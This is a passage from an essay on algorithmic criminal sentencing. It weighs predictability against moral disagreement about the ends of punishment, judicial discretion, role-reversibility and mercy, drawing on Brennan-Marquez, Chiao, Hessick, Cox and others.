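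Hessick objects to the whole approach and defends indeterminate sentencing by comparing rules with standards. A legislature can set a speed limit of 65 miles an hour or forbid driving unreasonably fast for the conditions. The limit is clearer, but it will sometimes punish safe drivers and permit dangerous driving. Standards work better when the relevant facts vary too much for anyone to write a good rule in advance, and she thinks sentencing is plainly such a case. The Guidelines' main author, Stephen Breyer, admitted that "the number of possible relevant distinctions is endless". Any rule will leave some out, so some offenders will get harsher or lighter sentences than they deserve. She concludes that retributivists, at least, should put proportionality before uniformity. She adds that criminal law already lets guilt depend on standards, such as whether a person acted reasonably.

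This is a good argument against crude rules. It is weaker against an algorithm, which can consider more factors than traditional legal rules, as Manchanda and colleagues note. But an algorithm will still miss whatever nobody recorded. More fundamentally, discretion lets each judge tailor the sentence to her own end. A retributivist who wants the punishment to fit the crime gains little from flexibility if the judge uses it to make an example of the offender.

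In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to increase sentences based on facts no jury had found. The court made the Guidelines advisory. Judges still have to consult them and explain their sentences, and appeal courts can overturn unreasonable ones. Markel, in the manuscript that Hessick discusses, wrote that most sentences still fell within the recommended ranges. Yet the Nebraska figures come from a federal court and appeared in 2012, so one judge could apparently still be twice as harsh as another given the same advice. This is a reason to doubt that an advisory algorithm would do much better.

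Hessick accepts Markel's criticism that American systems of discretion fail to require reasons or provide for appeals. She prefers the approach of countries such as Australia and New Zealand, where appeal courts gradually establish which factors judges may consider and sometimes suggest sentencing ranges. This approach also combines the views of many judges, but slowly and in public, and each decision starts from a real case. She concedes that sentences there still vary from judge to judge.

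### Who chooses the method

Robinson distinguishes three responses to moral disagreement. One, the moral solution, applies a theory or principle largely regardless of who disagrees with it. Choosing one theory risks choosing the wrong one, and she finds hardly anyone who recommends it. Others look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or would accept if they did not know their position in society. But people who agree on human rights can still disagree about how long a burglar should spend in prison.

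A compromise solution uses people's conflicting views to reach a fair or acceptable decision, much as friends settle on a holiday when one wants to ski and the other to snorkel. Robinson counts methods for combining opinions, including voting, as compromise solutions. An epistemic solution treats those views as evidence of what is morally right. If seven judges favour desert and three favour rehabilitation, a compromise might weight the ends at 70 and 30 per cent because each judge is entitled to an equal say. An epistemic solution might give the three judges more weight if they had thought harder about addiction. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao's proposal fits best as a compromise, since they do not expect it to settle who is right.

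Robinson also identifies a problem for their main argument. Decisions that depend on people's actual views will change as the people change, so in one sense they are less predictable than decisions under a single fixed theory. A sentencing formula that a court updated whenever a judge retired would have this problem. She doubts that anyone can say how large the overall effect would be. The court could reduce the unpredictability by announcing changes in advance and applying them only to later crimes.

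Somebody still has to choose how to compromise. Robinson quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who writes that society's aggregate ethical view depends on the method of aggregation. If judges disagree about whether to use the mean or the median, they could vote, but then they would need a rule for counting the votes. In practice a legislature has to end this regress. It is better suited to do so than a software company because voters can remove its members, though having the authority to choose does not mean it has chosen well.

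### Fixing the aim in advance

Cox has two arguments against picking the most plausible theory and building a machine to follow it, and both carry over easily to sentencing. Suppose legislators are 51 per cent confident in a theory on which two years and four years are equally acceptable for some crime, and 49 per cent confident in a theory on which only two years is right. A machine that follows the more plausible theory might give four years, even though two years is acceptable on both theories.

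Her other argument is that legislators should consider how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which two years is slightly too lenient, and 10 per cent confident in one on which four years is a grave injustice. If the grave injustice is 100 times as bad as the slight leniency, the expected badness of four years is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and that of two years is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. They should choose two years, even though they think it is probably slightly too lenient. Cox warns that this calculation is often impossible, because the badness of mistakes under rival theories may not be measurable on a common scale, or on any scale.

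The best reply is that designers can account for their uncertainty in the formula. A formula that gave two years in both examples would be as predictable as one that gave four. Cox's arguments therefore count much more against a machine that serves a single end than against one that combines several. They also give designers a reason to depart from a simple average when a sentence would be a terrible mistake according to one of the ends.

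Cox would answer that nobody can foresee every case, and a new one may reveal doubts about the principles themselves. She thinks the real question is how much to decide at once, which she compares to choosing between a set menu and à la carte. She sees some promise in machines designed to be uncertain about their objectives, so that they act cautiously and ask people questions.

That is a good reason not to automate strange cases, but a weaker one for ordinary burglaries, which courts see constantly. Leaving the decision to thoughtful, uncertain judges does not help a defendant predict it either, since one judge may be 90 per cent confident in a theory that her colleague thinks is probably false. A court could use the formula for routine cases and send unusual ones to a judge, much as Chiao encourages judges to set aside the algorithm's prediction when a case is highly unusual. It would then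 need a rule for what counts as unusual, because if each judge could decide that for herself, sentences would again depend on which judge a defendant got.

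## What the argument leaves to human judges

In the abstract of *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, Brennan-Marquez and Chiao ask only that the governance of courts take account of the gain in predictability from machine decisions, whatever else is good or bad about those decisions. People still have to choose the ends, check that the machine works and decide when something else matters more than predictability. The abstract doesn't say who should do these jobs. Both authors have written about human judges elsewhere, and Brennan-Marquez's other work seems at first to conflict with this article.

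### Chiao's comparison with existing courts

In a 2019 article, Chiao considers whether algorithms make criminal justice less fair, accountable and transparent. He takes each worry seriously but asks whether existing courts do any better. An algorithm that relies on arrest records may well repeat racial bias in policing, but so may a judge who reads the same records before deciding on bail. Chiao therefore proposes comparing who enters a stage of the process with who comes out. Suppose Black people make up 40 per cent of those arrested, 50 per cent of those judges detain and 40 per cent of those an algorithm detains. The algorithm has then added no bias, even if the police arrested too many Black people.

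Researchers can compare accuracy too. If the algorithm is better on either accuracy or fairness and no worse on the other, nobody has to trade them off. Chiao cites a study of New York bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted crime better than judges did, even when the researchers made it detain people in the same racial proportions as the police had arrested them. Where accuracy and fairness do conflict, Chiao leaves the choice to the moral judgment of the political community. The same answer would presumably apply to choosing the ends of punishment.

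He wants a specialised regulator to check the machines, because defendants and their lawyers seldom have the expertise to challenge a statistical model. A defendant could still object that the machine had used someone else's conviction. Relying on a regulator is sensible for risk scores, but less so for a formula that combines ends. The regulator's statisticians can confirm that retribution counts for 50 per cent of the sentence, but they have no special authority on whether it should.

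Chiao also compares algorithms with human judges on transparency. He admits that a reliable system is unsettling when not even experts can follow its reasoning. But judges' public reasons may not be their real ones, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with federal judges suggests. He returned to the question in *Transparency at Sentencing: Are Human Judges More Transparent Than Algorithms?*, a chapter in Ryberg and Roberts's *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The comparison is fair but incomplete, because stated reasons are useful even when they are not the real ones. An appeal court can overturn a sentence because the reasons are bad, and a judge who knows this cannot impose a sentence she cannot defend.

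In the 2019 article, Chiao accepted that several outcomes may be equally justifiable in one case, and that it may be defensible to let officials decide unclear cases differently once they have consulted an algorithm. But two years later, he and Brennan-Marquez called the randomness that comes from different decision-makers "intolerable". The two positions are compatible if the first applies to narrow sentencing ranges, such as 24 to 30 months, and the second to wide ones, such as 12 to 60 months. This reading is a reconstruction, and its weakness is that people who disagree about the ends of punishment will also disagree about how wide the justifiable range is.

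### What counts as an improvement

Chiao's comparisons remain open to the objection, in Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, that recognising a gain requires knowing the ideal. Van Wingerden and Plesničar prefer to ask whether human or machine judges are better able to make legitimate decisions. *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*, a short introduction to their chapter on the Leiden Law Blog, gives a mixed verdict. Machines would be consistent but opaque, and would repeat the bias in past sentences. Human judges are inconsistent and their brains are opaque too, but they can address an offender as one moral agent to another.

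Disagreement about ends makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose an algorithm cuts the average sentence for burglary from 32 months to 24. A retributivist who thinks burglars deserve 12 months will see this as an improvement, while someone who wants burglars off the street for five years will see it as a change for the worse. They can agree on how the algorithm's sentences differ from those of existing courts and still disagree about which are better.

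Predictability offers a partial answer, because it is possible to reduce the spread of sentences without changing the average. Take again the three judges who would give the same burglar 12, 24 and 60 months. The table shows how far their sentences, and those of two machines, would be from various ideals, in months:

| Ideal sentence | Average error of the three judges | Error of a machine at the mean (32) | Error of a machine at the median (24) |
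|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 32 | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | 28 | 28 | 36 |

The machine that gives the mean sentence never does worse than the judges do on average, whatever the ideal sentence is and whoever the judges are. This is because averaging lets sentences that are too long offset those that are too short. The retributivist and the person who wants five years can therefore both accept this machine without settling their argument. The machine that gives the median sentence does worse than the judges if the ideal is five years, so they could not both accept it.

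So van Wingerden and Plesničar are right about most reforms, but we can tell that this one is no worse on average without knowing the ideal sentence. The result does not help someone who cares only about how many sentences are exactly right. It applies only to sentences on a single scale, which excludes a choice between prison and treatment. It also assumes that the same sentence is ideal for every offender whom the machine treats alike, which an unusual case can easily disprove.

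### Role-reversibility

The standard reply to most arguments for human judges is what Cox calls the "Better Decision Argument", that people have a right to a good decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) avoid this reply by defending human judgment on the ground that it matters who decides, even if the machine decides better.

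Brennan-Marquez and Henderson begin from the premise that citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for judging one another, rather than waiting for an outside authority to hand down verdicts. Any citizen could have been the judge or the defendant. The judge should therefore be able to say that she is applying limits "we have decided to impose on ourselves", which this time fall on someone else. The defendant should be able to say that citizens run the process themselves, though someone else is running it today. They conclude that whoever judges must also be vulnerable to judgment, a condition they call role-reversibility. A machine fails this test because no court can send it to prison, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

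Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think that people take judging more seriously when they could be judged themselves. But they hold that this role-reversibility has value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. In a sympathetic review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, Frank Pasquale adds that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can viscerally grasp the boredom and violence of prison.

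Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury, and their argument is easier to accept for jurors than for judges. Judges are subject to the law of burglary, but very few will be sentenced under it. If being subject to the law is enough to make someone vulnerable, then legislators who vote for a sentencing formula are vulnerable too, and can say that they have imposed it on themselves. If vulnerability requires a realistic chance of standing trial, many human judges don't have it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that legislators never face the particular defendant, while jurors respond to him "as humans, not as officials". That difference is real, but it has more to do with meeting the defendant than with being able to change places with him.

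Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, people who must live under their own rules have a reason not to make them cruel. A machine with no interests of its own might not need that restraint, though its owners might. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say that even if a machine gives a burglar exactly the sentence a good judge would have given, something is missing because no fellow citizen has judged him. It is hard to say whether that matters enough to justify a less predictable sentence, and defendants might well disagree about it.

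### Why mercy might resist automation

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, suggests why. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. If programmers added a rule that took a year off the sentence of anyone with a terminal illness, every dying offender would be entitled to that year, and the reduction would no longer be mercy. Adding more rules would only create more entitlements. The programmers could instead have the machine shorten sentences at random, but an offender released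 early by chance has not been shown mercy.

This reconstruction is an argument against fixed rules, but not obviously against every machine. A language model could read the whole file and recommend leniency for a reason no programmer foresaw. To exclude that, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez must also claim that mercy has to come from someone who might have needed it herself. The lecture summary is also more cautious than the 2023 article. It describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than consistency or justice, and frames the question as how humans and machines should share responsibility.

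*Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who calls mercy a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Markel, who thought that mercy towards an offender would undermine a basic norm of fair dealing. For both, a machine's inability to show mercy would be an advantage. Mercy's defenders include the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

### A burglar whose son has died

Suppose a machine sentences every burglar with a certain record to 24 months. One of them is in jail awaiting sentence when his only child dies of an illness. He is as much to blame for the burglary as before, and as likely to commit another. A shorter sentence would not deter anyone or help reform him. None of the four ends of punishment supports reducing his sentence, yet many people would want the court to release him early.

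The argument from predictability favours 24 months. If judges decided and one in three would show mercy, the burglar's release would depend on which judge he got. A legislature could add the death of a child to the formula, which would be predictable and humane. But the next burglar might have suffered a misfortune nobody had thought to list.

The 2023 argument implies that the court should keep a human judge who can relent, though she need not do so, because mercy is undeserved and the burglar has no right to it. Role-reversibility applies much more widely, because it is a reason for a human being to judge every burglar, bereaved or not. Chiao would start with what courts do now. A judge who gets through dozens of guilty pleas in a morning may never hear about the son, and a judge who does hear about him may be readier to pity defendants who remind her of her own children. But Chiao thinks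 algorithms are most promising in routine cases and accepts that the final decision should take account of facts a crude model misses, so he too would probably want a person to look at this case.

Disagreement about ends can be a reason to use a machine even if role-reversibility is a reason not to. The qualifier "prima facie" allows for both, so the 2021 article does not contradict Brennan-Marquez's other work. But the qualifier leaves the practical conflict unresolved, because it means that predictability can lose to other values without specifying when. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez describe role-reversibility as a reason of duty that holds even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". That does not resolve the conflict either, since Brennan-Marquez and Chiao defend predictability as a requirement of fairness, which is not simply a utilitarian benefit.

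The stronger language in both articles makes the conflict worse. If it is intolerable for sentences to depend on which human judge hears the case, and judgment in a democracy must be role-reversible, then neither human judges with discretion nor machines are acceptable. That leaves human judges who agree about ends or who follow a binding chart. A judge who only reads a number off a chart, though vulnerable to the law, is hardly exercising judgment.

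One possible reconciliation, again a reconstruction, is to let the machine set a maximum sentence that a person could only reduce. The burglar would know the worst that could happen to him, as he would under the jury trial lottery that Brennan-Marquez helped to propose. Some luck would return, because judges could differ in how often they reduced sentences. If one judge halved the sentence in 2 per cent of cases and another in 40 per cent, their average sentences would be about 23.8 and 19.2 months. That difference of about four and a half months is far smaller than the four years between the most lenient and the harshest of the three judges. A single panel for the whole state could narrow it further.

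This arrangement would preserve mercy, and it would partly achieve role-reversibility if every offender could ask for mercy and a person had to answer. It would not satisfy Markel, because two equally guilty burglars could still serve different terms.

### Whether judges would use the power

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, doubt that humans and machines combine well. They cite evidence that people readily defer to automated systems, overlook the systems' errors, and often make the result less accurate when they do depart from the output. In one experiment, Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave participants the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's highest court requires, and the warnings had no significant effect on the participants' decisions. Solove and Matsumi also expect outside pressure to follow the algorithm, since a judge who departs from it may have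 to give a long justification that following it would not require.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, on the other hand, found that judges often override risk scores. How much judges defer probably depends on the tool and the court, but both habits are a problem for the proposed division of labour, because judges who always defer will never show mercy and those who override freely will bring back much of the lottery.

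Solove and Matsumi share the familiar worry about automating decisions with contested goals, but they also argue that automation can advance some goals more than others simply because those goals are easier for machines to achieve. Courts have plenty of data on rearrest but very little on blame. A formula that officially gives most weight to desert could therefore drift towards preventing crime as its designers improved the parts they could measure.

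Like Creel and Hellman, Solove and Matsumi see some virtue in inconsistent decisions. They think such decisions may also reflect a society's mixed feelings about an issue. But a society with mixed feelings about burglary can express them by giving every burglar a middling sentence instead of giving one burglar 12 months and the next one 60.

A court could reduce the risk that people defer to the machine by asking them a different question from the one the machine was used to answer. Members of a mercy panel would consider only what the formula leaves out, such as the death of the burglar's son. They would not check the calculation or estimate the burglar's risk. Solove and Matsumi have yet to see "a workable blueprint" for combining human and machine decisions, and they would reasonably want to know how often the panel granted mercy.
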